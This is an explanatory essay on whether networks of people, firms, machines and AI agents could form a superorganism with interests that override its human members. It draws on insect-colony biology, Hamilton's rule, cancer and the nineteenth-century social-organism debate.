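# Whether a superorganism made of human-built systems could have interests that override those of its human members

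## What the question means

A superorganism is a group of organisms that behaves, in important respects, as one organism. The standard example is a colony of ants or honeybees. Writers have long described human society this way, and some extend the idea to the whole network of firms, states, markets, machines and software through which people now get their food and wages. In this picture, people play roughly the part that cells play in a body. If the picture is even partly right, the superorganism might have interests of its own, and these might override the interests of the people in it.

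One invented example is a delivery network that brings parcels to homes across a region. It consists of two retailers, a warehouse company, a dozen haulage firms, a routing program and a few hundred AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some agents buy space on vans, and others set drivers' shifts and bonuses. A thousand people work in the network, but no single person directs it. Each firm has managers, but they see little beyond their own contracts, and a driver's bonus on a given evening results from thousands of bids between programs. Parcels usually arrive within 24 hours. When a flood closes a depot, delivery times rise to 30 hours. Bids rise, routes change to avoid the water, drivers take extra shifts, and two days later delivery times are back to 24 hours.

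The delivery network is a human-built system, meaning an organised network of people, institutions, machines and software that people made. So is a firm, a stock market or a state. Whether any of them is also a superorganism depends partly on how strictly one defines the word. According to *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* (2023), recent definitions are strict, requiring that workers take on their caste before adulthood and stay unmated for life, while queens do the reproducing. A haulage firm doesn't meet this requirement, since its drivers have children of their own. In his 1910 lecture *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities directed to getting food, producing offspring and protecting itself and them from disturbance. He thought an ant colony literally met this description,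 and he also counted human society as a real organism. The looser definition at the start of this section leaves the human case open to argument.

### Three senses of "interest"

Arguments about superorganisms often slip between three things that the word "interest" can mean.

A goal is a state that a system steers towards and returns to after disturbance, whether or not it feels anything. A thermostat has a goal, and the delivery network appears to have one too, judging by what happened in the flood. A functional good is whatever helps a thing do what selection or a designer shaped it to do. Water is a functional good for a plant, and accurate maps and sound tyres are functional goods for the delivery network. Welfare is how well a subject's existence goes for that subject. The thousand workers certainly have welfare, but nobody could find out whether the network does by watching parcel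 times.

Ants give the clearest example of a collective goal. In *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism* (2015), O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks imitated a predator by removing ants from colonies that were looking for a new nest. When they took ants from inside the nest, the colony evacuated. When they took ants from the edge of the area that scouts were exploring, the colony withdrew into the nest. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, but few people would say it has a real goal. Unlike the marble, the colony moved in opposite directions depending on where ants were disappearing. This is decent evidence that the colony has a goal, roughly to keep away from predators, though it leaves open whether a colony feels anything like fear.

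In ants the goal and the functional good usually go together, but a parasite can separate them. Wheeler described queens that enter the nest of another species, kill the resident queen or bring about her death, and win acceptance from her workers. The workers still feed larvae and tend the brood, so most of the states towards which the colony steered are still in place. But the larvae now belong to the intruder, and once the old workers have died, only her species remains in the nest. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Wheeler said he could detect no purpose in a colony beyond maintaining itself until it could produce more colonies of the same kind. By that measure, the workers' behaviour no longer serves their own colony's purpose, even though it looks much the same.

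Something similar could happen in the delivery network. If agents deliver parcels within 24 hours by postponing van repairs, they would meet the goal this month but wear out the vans they need to meet it next year.

A stock market clearly has a functional good, since it serves to match buyers with sellers and needs plenty of traders and honest company accounts to do so. It has a goal only in a weak sense. The price of a share moves until orders to buy and sell balance, but the market doesn't steer the index toward any particular level, and prices can stay low for years after a crash. Commentators who report that "the market wants" lower interest rates mean that many traders want them. The welfare harmed in a crash is that of traders and savers, and hardly anyone thinks the market itself suffers too.

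### Two senses of "override"

A system overrides people in practice when its goals conflict with their interests and the system's goals determine what happens. It overrides them morally when its interests give a stronger reason for action than people's interests do.

Suppose the roads are icy one evening and most of the drivers would prefer that nobody went out. When deliveries start to run late, the agents raise the bonus. They also rank drivers by how often they accept work, so a driver who stays at home can expect fewer shifts next week. A haulage firm that kept its vans in would probably lose its next contract to a firm that didn't, so the vans go out. This is override, and it can happen without any feeling in the network or ill will in anybody. It does require a goal, so harm alone is not enough. A market crash that wipes out people's savings does them terrible harm, as a landslide might,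 but it is not override, because the market was not steering towards a state that won out over their interests.

The reverse case is just as possible. If an ant colony did feel something, as a colony, and having its nest flooded was dreadful for it, a householder with a garden hose could still wash it away in a minute. The colony would have welfare but no power, and the only question left would be the moral one of whether the householder had wronged it, and how seriously. Since a system could prevail over people without having feelings, or have feelings and be powerless, evidence about who prevails does not settle who matters morally.

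### The worry, step by step

The claim that worries people is about practice, and it has four steps:

1. People, machines and software form a whole.
2. The whole has goals.
3. Those goals conflict with the interests of people in it.
4. Where they conflict, the whole prevails.

A sceptic could reject any of these steps. Perhaps the delivery network is only a collection of contracts, not a whole. Perhaps 24-hour delivery is simply the retailers' goal, which they wrote into those contracts, and everyone else is working for the retailers. Perhaps the conflict is minor, since the drivers want wages and the network can't run without drivers. Or perhaps the conflict is real but the drivers' interests prevail, because they strike or a legislature caps their hours, and parcels take 30 hours from then on. These doubts compound. For illustration, someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, supposing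 the earlier ones true, should give the whole claim about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Whether human-built systems form a single whole probably matters less than the biological language suggests. If a loose collection of firms and programs sends drivers on to icy roads, it makes little difference to the drivers that evening whether a biologist would call the collection an organism. The answer mostly affects how long the override would last, because a tightly integrated whole is harder to leave and harder to break up.

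A separate, moral claim is that the interests of such a system could, at least sometimes, give people stronger reason to act than their own interests do. This requires the system to have interests that count morally, and having a goal does not seem to be enough. Nobody owes it to a thermostat to keep the room at 20 degrees. Having things that are good for its functioning does not seem to be enough either. Oil is good for an engine, but someone who lets the engine seize wrongs its owner, if anyone. Some philosophers would disagree, but the most promising way to defend the moral claim is to argue that the system has welfare, and that this welfare is large or important enough to outweigh that of the people in it.

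Keeping the delivery network running may matter more than one driver's evening at home, because the network brings insulin to patients and pays a thousand workers. But then the interests of the patients and the other workers outweigh the driver's, and the network adds no interest of its own. When people speak of "the national interest" or "the good of the company", they often make the same mistake of crediting the nation or company with interests that belong to individuals.

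Neither claim supports the other. A person who accepts all four steps of the practical claim but rejects the moral one has good reason to resist the system while resistance still works. A person could also think that some large collective would deserve great moral weight and still be confident that no such collective will ever coerce anyone.

### Where the idea came from

People have compared society to a body since at least Aristotle's time, and early on they used the comparison to keep members in their place. Heylighen (2012), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, recounts how the consul Menenius Agrippa calmed the Roman plebeians in the fifth century BCE by arguing that the hands should not rebel against the other organs, or the entire body would perish.

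In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the natural body as a machine. He reasoned that life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part within, so a watch or any other engine that moves itself has an artificial life. The state, he wrote, is an "Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than the natural one. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, and reward and punishment are its nerves, because they move each member to do his duty. The agreements by which people first joined together correspond to God's "Let us make man". The state's business was the people's safety, and it was made for natural man, "for whose protection and defence it was intended". In the terms used here, its functional good derives wholly from the good of its members. Even so, the analogy leaves some room for the state's good to conflict with its members' good, and later writers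 would leave more. Sedition counts as sickness whatever the grievance behind it, and the state can use reward and punishment to move unwilling members.

Samuel Butler wrote about the threat from machines in *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, and again in *The Book of the Machines*, a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The chapter is presented as the narrator's translation of a treatise by an imaginary author. The imaginary author begins with the earth as a hot, lifeless ball, on which an observer would have been sure that consciousness could never arise, though it did. He argues that either behaviour that looks mechanical contains some consciousness, in which case the higher machines already have the germ of it, or conscious humans descend from things that had none, in which case conscious machines could descend from the present ones. To support the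 first possibility, he describes a potato that sends its shoots across a dark cellar towards the window, and says, "He knows perfectly well what he wants and how to get it." The potato's behaviour shows only that it has a goal, and he infers a mind from it. But his practical argument doesn't depend on that inference. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants the most advanced ones destroyed while people can still do it. He also observes that when one locomotive whistles and another gives way, the signal passes through a driver's ears, and he asks whether machines will one day no longer need those ears. In the delivery network, the agents already exchange their bids without a human relaying them.

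Butler's author also remarked that a hen's eggshell is as much a device as an egg-cup is. The biologist Gregory Stock used nearly the same idea 121 years later, in *Metaman* (1993), to argue that machines belong to a living body. Metaman is his name for humanity together with its technology, crops and livestock. Stock argued that shells and teeth are not alive but are still parts of an animal, because its cells laid them down and they fit into its form, and that machines are parts of Metaman in the same way. Herbert Spencer had built much of a sociology on such analogies in the nineteenth century, and Kirkus Reviews called Stock's idea "by no means original". The book stood out because it welcomed the superorganism. Stock accepted that there is a whole and that its long-term directions unfold "largely beyond individual control", but he denied that it conflicts with its human members. He wrote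 that belonging to Metaman "does not enslave or diminish us", since it feeds and shelters people and gives them travel, music and fresh fruit in winter that royalty would once have envied. Heylighen was similarly hopeful in *The Global Superorganism* (2007), where he expected tighter integration to bring more freedom and diversity.

Stock's evidence, though, concerns the average person in developed countries during a period when the system depended on such people at nearly every point. In *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, his review of the book, the roboticist Hans Moravec found the picture of a global organism convincing but drew a different forecast from it. He argued that Metaman evolves so fast that "old-style humans will not long remain competitive components", and that automation was already squeezing them out of productive work. They could hope for a comfortable retirement, or for help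 in rebuilding themselves into something more useful. Moravec was not much troubled by this, because he regarded the losses as the birth pangs of something grander. That is a judgement about what matters, and it needs a different defence from his forecast.

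## How organisms and insect colonies subordinate their parts

Moravec's forecast assumes that a whole will discard its components once they are no longer worth maintaining. Bodies and insect colonies routinely do this. A human body kills billions of its cells every day, and a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies because she can't pull out her barbed sting. Yet cells and bees both descend from ancestors that lived and reproduced on their own. Those ancestors became parts through a transition in individuality, in which independent units form a new unit that reproduces as a whole. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) counts among these transitions the assembly of genes into chromosomes, the merger of ancient microbes into the complex cells of animals and plants, the origin of many-celled organisms and the origin of some insect societies.

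Biologists often discuss these changes in terms of a part's evolutionary interest, meaning whatever would leave the most copies of its genes in later generations. This is a kind of functional good, since selection shaped the part to achieve it, but it is separate from welfare. A worker bee might serve her evolutionary interest by dying in pain, if bees feel pain. So the claim, common in this field, that a part "loses nothing" by dying does not settle whether its death matters morally.

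### Shared descent

A gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense ought to die out, because its bearers leave fewer offspring. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how such a gene can spread anyway, which is that the animal receiving the help may carry the same gene. Suppose the act costs the helper c offspring and gives a relative b extra ones. Let r be the relatedness between the two, roughly the chance that a gene in the helper has a copy in the relative because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. The gene loses c through the helper and gains b, discounted by r, through the relative. Selection therefore favours the act when

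rb > c

Under Hamilton's rule, relatedness (r) determines how large a benefit must be for selection to favor helping. Between human siblings r is 1/2, so an act that leaves the helper with one fewer child must give a sibling more than two extra children. Between strangers r is about zero, so no benefit is large enough unless some of it comes back to the helper.

Almost every cell in a person's body descends by copying from the same fertilised egg, so r = 1 between a liver cell and its neighbours, apart from a few mutations, and the rule becomes b > c. The cost c is zero, because a liver cell can't become a sperm or an egg, and all its descendants will die with the body however often it divides. Its genes can reach the next generation only through the cells that produce sperm or eggs, which carry the same genes. Suppose a virus infects the liver cell, and the cell's survival would lower the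 person's expected number of children by a millionth. Dying at once then gives b = 0.000001 and c = 0, which satisfies the rule.

Mutations pile up as cells divide, so relatedness within a body slowly falls. Starting each generation from a single cell restores it. If an animal grew from a clump of its parent's cells, the clump might include rival lineages that would keep competing in the offspring. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* offers a different explanation of the single-cell stage, at least for organisms that reproduce asexually. Releasing one cell at a time keeps the parent group as large as possible, and a large group may be safer or more fertile. The two explanations are compatible, and a single-cell start reduces conflict whichever accounts for its origin.

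### Division of labour and programmed cell death

High relatedness allows some parts to give up reproduction altogether. In the green alga *Volvox carteri*, about 2,000 small cells beat their whip-like tails to keep the colony near the light, while about 16 large cells divide to form new colonies. The small cells die soon after the young colonies leave. Animals go further and set aside a separate reproductive line, the germ line, often early in development. Every other cell can then affect the next generation only by helping the germ line reproduce.

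Specialisation also makes it harder for cells to return to living alone. Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, studied mutations that help a cell inside a group but harm it when it lives alone. As these accumulate, a cell that leaves the group does worse than its free-living ancestors did. Each mutation can benefit a cell that is already in a group when it arises, and the loss of independence is a side effect.

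Many animal cells also carry the machinery for their own destruction. In programmed cell death, a cell breaks down its DNA and proteins in an orderly way, and other cells clear up the remains. Some cells die this way because they are defective, for example because their DNA is badly damaged. A cell infected by a virus may also display viral fragments on its surface, which prompts immune cells to kill it. But healthy cells can undergo programmed cell death too. A human hand starts out shaped like a paddle, and the fingers separate because the cells between them die. This is one of the clearest cases of instrumental treatment, which means keeping, shaping or discarding a part only according to what it contributes to the whole.

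### Cancer

The argument about the liver cell applies to genes that have passed through many generations of bodies, but not to a new mutation that arises in one cell during one lifetime. If the mutation makes the cell divide faster, or stop responding to the signals that normally make it die, the cell's descendants will start to outnumber their neighbours. Selection among the cells of that body favours them for as long as the body lasts, which is how a cancer grows. About half of human tumours have mutations in the gene for p53, a protein that can trigger the death of a cell with damaged DNA.

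Bodies keep most cancers small, and one that grows unchecked normally dies with its host. Rainey describes a few exceptions, the transmissible cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, whose cells pass from one animal to another and have kept evolving long after the animal they began in died. The dog cancer started as part of a dog and is now a parasite of dogs, no more closely related to its hosts than one dog is to another.

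Cancer is good evidence that a whole has to maintain control over its parts. Even where relatedness (r) is close to 1 and the body has evolved elaborate defences, parts sometimes escape that control. But cancer gives little reason to think that the parts benefit from escaping, since most tumours destroy the only environment they can live in.

### Bacteria that gained as groups and lost as cells

Animal bodies finished subordinating their cells long ago. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues set out to observe the early stages of this process in the laboratory, starting with something very like a cancer.

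The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, kept in a still glass of broth, soon produces mutants that make too much glue. Their daughter cells stick together after dividing and form a mat at the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. But making glue uses resources. Further mutants that stop making it can still live in the mat, and they multiply until the mat weakens and collapses.

The experimenters used the cheats to reproduce the mat, in effect making them the germ line and the mat the body. Each generation started from a single glue-making type, which had six days to grow a mat. By then the mat had to be intact and contain some cheats. The experimenters moved only the cheats into fresh broth, where they had three days to give rise to new glue-makers. The most common of these founded the next mat.

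In a first trial, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats didn't produce cheats in time. For the main experiment, which ran for ten generations, the team grouped 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, the team replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population, so a successful line could now leave more than one descendant. The team then competed the evolved lines and their ancestors against a marked strain. They measured a line's fitness as the number of new mats it left relative to the marked strain, and the fitness of its cells as the number of cells in its mats at the end of the six days.

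The evolved lines produced more mats than their ancestors did, but their mats contained fewer cells. This is fitness decoupling, in which a collective's reproductive success rises but that of its individual parts does not.

A control experiment helps to show why the decoupling happened. The procedure was the same except that the team threw the cheats away and used glue-makers to start both phases. Lines improved here too, but so did their cells, and the cells' better growth was enough to explain the lines' success. So competition between groups alone didn't produce decoupling. Decoupling also required a life cycle in which groups had to switch reliably between two forms, which fast-growing cells didn't automatically do well. The team traced the switch in the fittest line to a mutation that damaged DNA repair. The mutation made one short run of repeated DNA letters prone to gain or lose a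 letter, which turned glue production off and on.

The improvement in the lines was only modestly significant (p = 0.039, with 14 evolved lines), although the fall in cell numbers was clearer (p = 0.0027). The meaning of "cell fitness" is also open to question. A slow-growing cell in a line that survives will have more descendants after ten generations than a fast-growing cell in a line that dies out, so the cells in successful lines did well over the long run. The experiment supports the narrower claim that selection among groups can lower the short-term output of the parts.

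Groups also need to stay separate for this to work. In a follow-up study, *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues made cells from different lineages compete during the dispersal phase. Selection then favoured cell growth at the expense of the group.

Fitness decoupling concerns numbers of offspring, so the term doesn't apply when a company's profits rise and its workers' wages fall, though people sometimes use it that way. Such a change may still be unjust.

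### Honeybees that police each other

The members of a honeybee colony are much less closely related than the cells of a body. Worker honeybees can't mate, but they have working ovaries, and in bees, ants and wasps an unfertilised egg develops into a male. A worker could therefore have sons, and her relatedness to each would be 1/2 because she would pass on half her genes to him.

A worker's brothers are the queen's sons and have no father. A gene in the worker came from the queen with probability 1/2, and the queen passed the same copy to a given brother with probability 1/2, so the worker's relatedness to her brother is 1/4.

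Her relatedness to her sisters' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with. A male has only one set of genes, so all his daughters receive identical copies from him, and relatedness between full sisters is 3/4. Half-sisters are related only through the queen, by 1/4. If k males father equal shares of the workers, then a sister picked at random is a full sister with probability 1/k, and a worker's average relatedness to her sisters is

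(1/k) × 3/4 + (1 − 1/k) × 1/4 = 1/4 + 1/(2k)

A sister passes half her genes to her son, which halves the figure:

relatedness to a sister's son = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

If the queen has mated with one male, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8, more than the 1/4 for a brother. With two mates it is exactly 1/4, and with ten it is 0.15. A worker always gains most, per male, from a son of her own. But if the queen has more than two mates, the worker also gains when the queen's eggs replace those of other workers. The biologist Francis Ratnieks gave the predicted behaviour the name worker policing. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so honeybees were a good species in which to look for it.

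In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers destroy each other's eggs. Ratnieks explains the method in a university lecture, *Male Production*. The experimenters took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They moved both kinds into neighbouring cells of a comb, then put the comb in a third hive, behind a screen that kept the resident queen away. Within an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone. All 15 colonies they studied discriminated against worker-laid eggs.

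In experiments using this technique, workers have typically killed about 98 percent of worker-laid eggs, but also about half of the queen-laid ones. The handling, or the move to an unrelated colony, probably inflates the second figure. When researchers left queen-laid eggs in place, workers removed over two days only about 10 percent of those in cells meant for males.

Policing seems to work in ordinary hives as well. P. Kirk Visscher crossed pale queens with dark males, so that all the queen's sons would be pale and half of any workers' sons would be dark. After screening thousands of males, he estimated that about one in a thousand was a worker's son.

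Biologists disagree about how much of this relatedness explains. The rival account is that egg-laying workers are bad for the colony, perhaps because they do less work, so policing pays by making the colony more productive. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* calls these the relatedness hypothesis and the efficiency hypothesis, and argues that researchers had neglected the second. The two fit into one inequality. Suppose that each worker-laid egg that workers destroy lets the colony raise m more of the queen's sons. Policing then pays when

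m × 1/4 > 1/8 + 1/(4k)

With ten mates, m only has to exceed 0.6, but with one mate it has to exceed 1.5, which is still possible if egg-laying is disruptive enough.

Relatedness seems to make policing more likely, but it isn't necessary. Ratnieks's lecture reports a comparison of 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, biologists had found policing in all seven species they had checked. They also found it in seven of the 34 species where this was not the case. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that one species of carpenter ant destroyed worker-laid eggs in large colonies but not in young ones, though relatedness was the same in both. This doesn't fit a simple efficiency explanation either, because worker reproduction should do the most damage in small colonies.

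Honeybee workers stop each other from breeding. A colony may have 50,000 workers, far too many for a queen to watch, but each worker gains from preventing the others from having sons, even though she would gain from having one herself. The haulage firms on the icy evening are in a similar position, since they keep each other on the road although none of them particularly wants to be there. A whole can therefore prevail over all of its parts without anything controlling them from above.

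Ratnieks also found that policing deters workers from laying eggs. Across nine species of wasp and the honeybee, the more effectively workers killed each other's eggs, the fewer workers laid any. Only between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand honeybee workers lay eggs while there is a queen. Workers do lay eggs in hives that have lost their queen, so the rarity of laying under a queen does not show that they have no interest in breeding. Where enforcement is good, then, a lack of visible conflict is weak evidence that interests agree. The same caution applies when people seem content with a firm or a state that could easily punish them.

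### Ants that signal their own infection

Policing works against the interest of the worker whose eggs are removed. Some parts go further and cooperate in their own destruction. The garden ant *Lasius neglectus* keeps its pupae, the stage between larva and adult, in cocoons. When a fungus fatally infects a pupa, workers open the cocoon, bite the pupa and disinfect it, which kills both the pupa and the fungus before the infection spreads. Earlier work had shown that the workers respond to a change in the pupa's smell, but the smell might have been only a by-product of the disease.

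Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, tested whether the smell was a by-product of infection. They infected some pupae and gave others a sham treatment, then kept each pupa either alone or with two workers. If the smell were a by-product, infected pupae should have produced it with or without workers present. To distinguish the pupa's own chemicals from any that rubbed off from the workers, the team first fed the workers sugar containing a heavier form of carbon.

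Among 323 worker pupae, two waxy compounds increased only in those that were both infected and accompanied by workers. Immune genes were more active in all infected pupae, whether or not workers were present. The pupae seem to produce the smell when workers are there to detect it, which makes it a signal. The team also coated healthy pupae with either extracts from signalling pupae or a control extract, and workers opened more cocoons in the first group. For worker pupae, this result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.0496 on a one-sided test), so the first experiment is stronger evidence that the smell is a signal.

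Young queens didn't signal when infected. The team tested 103 queen pupae and infected 64 of them, using a fungal dose about ten times higher than for worker pupae, partly because queen pupae are much larger. The infected queens' smell didn't change, with or without workers present. However, they were also controlling the infection. In worker pupae the fungus kept multiplying, whereas in queen pupae it peaked and then fell almost threefold. Dawson and colleagues conclude that a pupa signals when its own defences have failed, and they expect that a queen pupa would signal too if the infection overwhelmed her. The queens' failure to signal could also be selfish, since a future queen has a lot to lose. Testing queen pupae with overwhelming infections would separate the two explanations, but the team hasn't done this.

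Hamilton's rule may explain why a worker pupa would signal. Workers of this species normally have no offspring, so a pupa that signals gives up almost no reproduction of its own (c is close to zero), and even low relatedness (r) to the ants that benefit is enough. Dawson and colleagues also point to the high relatedness typical of ant colonies, but that may matter less here. They collected their ants from introduced populations that form supercolonies with many queens, and having many queens usually lowers relatedness among workers. The signal may also have evolved in ancestors that lived in smaller families.

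Risk-taking follows the same pattern in other species. According to *Queens stay, workers leave*, some termite soldiers and ant workers burst open and cover attackers in sticky fluid, but nobody has seen a queen do it. Insects likely to take over reproduction later also avoid dangerous jobs such as defence. Colonies don't discard members indiscriminately, either. Dawson and colleagues point out that destroying every infected pupa would waste those that could recover, including queens that took a lot of resources to rear. In a system like this, a part is safer if it is likely to be useful and would take a lot of resources to replace.

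### Mergers of unrelated partners

Bodies and insect colonies both grew out of families, a type of transition Rainey calls fraternal. In the other type, which he calls egalitarian, unrelated partners combine. Mitochondria, which release energy in complex cells, descend from partners that joined their hosts in this way. Aphids and *Buchnera* bacteria are a later example. The bacteria make nutrients that are missing from the plant sap aphids eat, and a mother aphid passes the bacteria to her young. Neither partner can now reproduce for long without the other.

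Kinship does almost nothing to hold an aphid and its bacteria together, because their relatedness, the r in Hamilton's rule, is effectively zero. A bacterium gains when its aphid breeds only because its own descendants travel inside the young. If it could move easily to a different aphid, natural selection would do little to keep it from harming its current host. A merger therefore depends on tying the partners' reproduction together. Unlike a liver cell or a worker ant, neither partner gives up reproducing for the other's sake.

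This arrangement protects the partner species but not its individual members. An aphid lineage that got rid of all its *Buchnera* would soon die out, but any one bacterium among millions is easy to replace. Likewise, a guarantee that a system will always need people, if anyone could give one, would offer limited comfort to a particular person.

The people in a human-built system are mostly unrelated to each other, and they share no ancestry with software, so kinship can't align the interests of the parts of a human-AI composite as it does in a body. The self-sacrifice of cells and ants is therefore a poor guide to how people will behave. But some of the other mechanisms, such as mutual enforcement and dependence on the group, don't require kinship.

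### When parts become expendable

The checklist below applies the conditions from these cases to a driver in the delivery network. The first three explain how evolution could produce parts that cooperate in their own disposal, and the driver mostly doesn't meet them. The other four can hold in a system that never evolved in the biological sense, and whether the driver meets them depends on facts that can change, such as the price of a substitute. No single condition is enough. A young queen, for example, depends on her colony but is hard to replace.

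| Condition | Liver cell | Worker ant or honeybee | Delivery driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part has little reproduction of its own to lose | Yes | Yes, while others prevent it or it has no offspring | No |
| Its genes reach the next generation through the whole | Yes | Yes, through relatives | No |
| Wholes reproduce and compete, so that selection can act on them | Yes | Yes | Weakly: firms compete and copy each other |
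| Other parts can detect and stop one that acts for itself | Usually; cancer is the exception | Yes, in species that police | Partly: refusing work costs shifts |
| The part can't manage outside the whole | Yes | Yes | No, though leaving may be costly |
| The whole can replace it cheaply | Usually | Usually | Depends on the supply of drivers and on automation |
| Keeping it costs the whole more than it contributes | When infected or damaged | When fatally infected | When a cheaper substitute does the job |

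## Whether people and their machines could form one organism

A delivery driver does not meet most of the biological conditions that make a cell or a worker ant expendable. The network might still be a looser kind of organism whose parts are less expendable. Writers who believed that society was literally alive usually pointed to general features of living things, such as growth, and Herbert Spencer drew up the best-known list of these features.

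### Spencer's likenesses and differences

Spencer argued in *The Social Organism* (1860) that societies grow, and he objected to Hobbes's version of the comparison, in which people put the state together deliberately, as they might a watch. No ruler had told Lancashire to make cotton or Staffordshire to make pots. People took up these trades to earn a living, and in doing so created a division of labour that nobody had planned. Spencer wrote that if it suddenly stopped, multitudes would be dead within a week.

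He listed four ways in which societies resemble organisms:

1. They start small and grow, some of them to ten thousand times their original size.
2. Their structure becomes more complex as they grow.
3. Their parts come to depend on each other, until each can live only because the rest do.
4. The whole outlives its parts, which are born, work and die while it carries on.

The delivery network could easily meet all four of Spencer's criteria. Spencer claimed that only organisms and societies meet them, but a forest does too. After a fire it grows back from a few seedlings and fills with more kinds of plant and animal. Its trees come to rely on fungi for minerals and on birds to spread their seeds, and the forest outlasts every one of its trees. Most ecologists now regard a forest as a community whose members compete as much as they help each other, though some early ecologists called it an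 organism. So the list picks out organised systems that last. It omits reproduction by the whole and anything that ties the interests of the parts to those of the whole, both of which bodies and ant colonies have.

Spencer was open about the differences, though he tried to shrink each one. Societies have no definite shape, but neither do many plants and simple animals. People are physically separate, whereas the cells of a body form a continuous mass. He answered that some simple organisms consist of cells scattered through jelly, and that crops and livestock fill the space between people with living matter of a lower kind. People also move about, whereas most cells stay where they are. But in their public roles, he said, people stay put as well. A farmer works the same land for decades, and a firm remains in its town after the founder dies, much as an organ remains while new cells replace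 old ones. (He gave a fourth difference, that all the members of a society have feelings and the society has none, which bears on the moral question.)

The replies about shape and contact seem fair. Ants in a colony are separate too, but biologists still call the colony a superorganism. The reply about movement is weaker, because it shows only that the jobs stay in place. Unlike a liver cell, a farmer can give up the land and open a shop in another country.

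### Huxley's reply

Spencer wanted a state that did little except keep the peace and enforce contracts. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, defending the new state schools in *Administrative Nihilism* (1871), pointed out that the analogy between a society and a body suggests the opposite. He wrote that the body's sovereign power "rules the individual components with a rod of iron". If the nervous system could interfere with a muscle only to stop it from hindering another muscle, he argued, the body would soon fail.

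He overstated the brain's role. The brain doesn't determine which liver cells divide, and honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs without a sovereign. But this strengthens his point against Spencer. The parts of an organism are subordinate whether or not anything rules them from the centre, so anyone who models society on an organism has to accept a lot of subordination, even if the government does very little.

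Huxley didn't want to live under a rod of iron either, and he didn't base his case on the analogy. He argued that societies depend on agreement, in which each member gives up some freedom in return for the advantages of living with others. He claimed that no higher organism develops by joining together beings that were once independent. A society seemed to him more like a molecule. Its atoms keep their own powers, and it breaks up when something outside draws some of them away.

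His notion of agreement is very thin, though. He held that a slave who works to avoid a flogging has made a contract with the slaveholder, and that a traveller who hands over a purse at gunpoint has made one with the highwayman. By this standard the drivers agreed to go out on the icy roads. People can agree in this sense and still have their interests overridden in practice. He is still right that people keep desires and abilities of their own, so they can sometimes withdraw.

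Biologists have since found a large exception to Huxley's claim about independent beings. The complex cell arose from the merger of two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. Huxley could reply that he was describing how a single body develops, and a human embryo does grow from one cell. Some slime moulds form their bodies from many separate cells, but he would hardly have called them higher organisms. Still, the merger shows that once-independent beings can become parts of a new organism, so the independence of people's ancestors doesn't rule this out for people. It is more useful to ask whether the partners can still return to living independently, which neither partner in the complex cell can do.

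### A society that makes its own parts

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen started from a definition of life as autopoiesis, or self-production, an idea from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components and, in doing so, sets itself apart from its surroundings. A cell is autopoietic because its chemical reactions make the molecules that carry out those same reactions. Heylighen argued that global society is autopoietic too, because people use tools and buildings to raise more people, and use machines to make more machines.

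Heylighen argued that a society can be an organism even though societies rarely reproduce, because reproduction isn't essential to life. A childless aunt, for example, is still alive. He added that societies do sometimes have offspring. Britain's colonies in North America and Australia inherited its language and customs and later became independent, much as a shoot from a vine can take root and become a separate plant.

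The example of the aunt helps with the question of what counts as "alive", but less with the question of interests. Her heart and immune system serve her survival because her ancestors reproduced and selection acted on them. There is only one global society, with no rivals and no ancestors of its own kind, so natural selection among global societies cannot have fitted people to serve it. If it has goals, they must come from something else, such as deliberate design or competition among the firms and states inside it.

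The boundary requirement is harder to meet. Maturana and Varela required an autopoietic system to produce its own boundary, as a cell produces its membrane, and they would have kept the term for biological organisms. People, goods and ideas cross the edges of a country all the time. The delivery network is even more open, since other companies make its vans and other people raised its drivers. Heylighen accepted this and concluded that only global society as a whole is properly autopoietic, not any country, firm or family. He suggested that its physical boundary is the atmosphere above and the rock below. Society didn't make these, but an organism can use a boundary it didn't make, as a hermit crab uses a shell. He also thought that police, courts and armies mark another kind of boundary by acting against outsiders and rule-breakers, as an immune system does.

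The crab is not a very good comparison, because it has a skin of its own inside the borrowed shell. But Heylighen's claim was more modest than he sometimes made it sound. He thought human society was more like a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive alone, than an ant nest, and he cared less about whether society is strictly a superorganism than about whether modelling it as one is useful. The model probably does help with some problems, such as tracing how a shortage of one component can stop factories on another continent. It doesn't help much with whether a system's interests could override those of its members, because whether a system makes its own parts doesn't determine how it treats people. A network can send drivers on to icy roads even though it didn't produce them, and a village that makes nearly everything it needs can still treat people well.

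### The stalled-transition debate

Human society may be an unfinished organism. Stearns (2007), in *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition*, raised the possibility that humans have stopped partway through the transition from individual to group. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* defends a similar view. Human cooperation appeared only once among primates and allowed our ancestors to spread across the planet, as one would expect of a major transition. On this account, the transition is incomplete because people within a group still compete.

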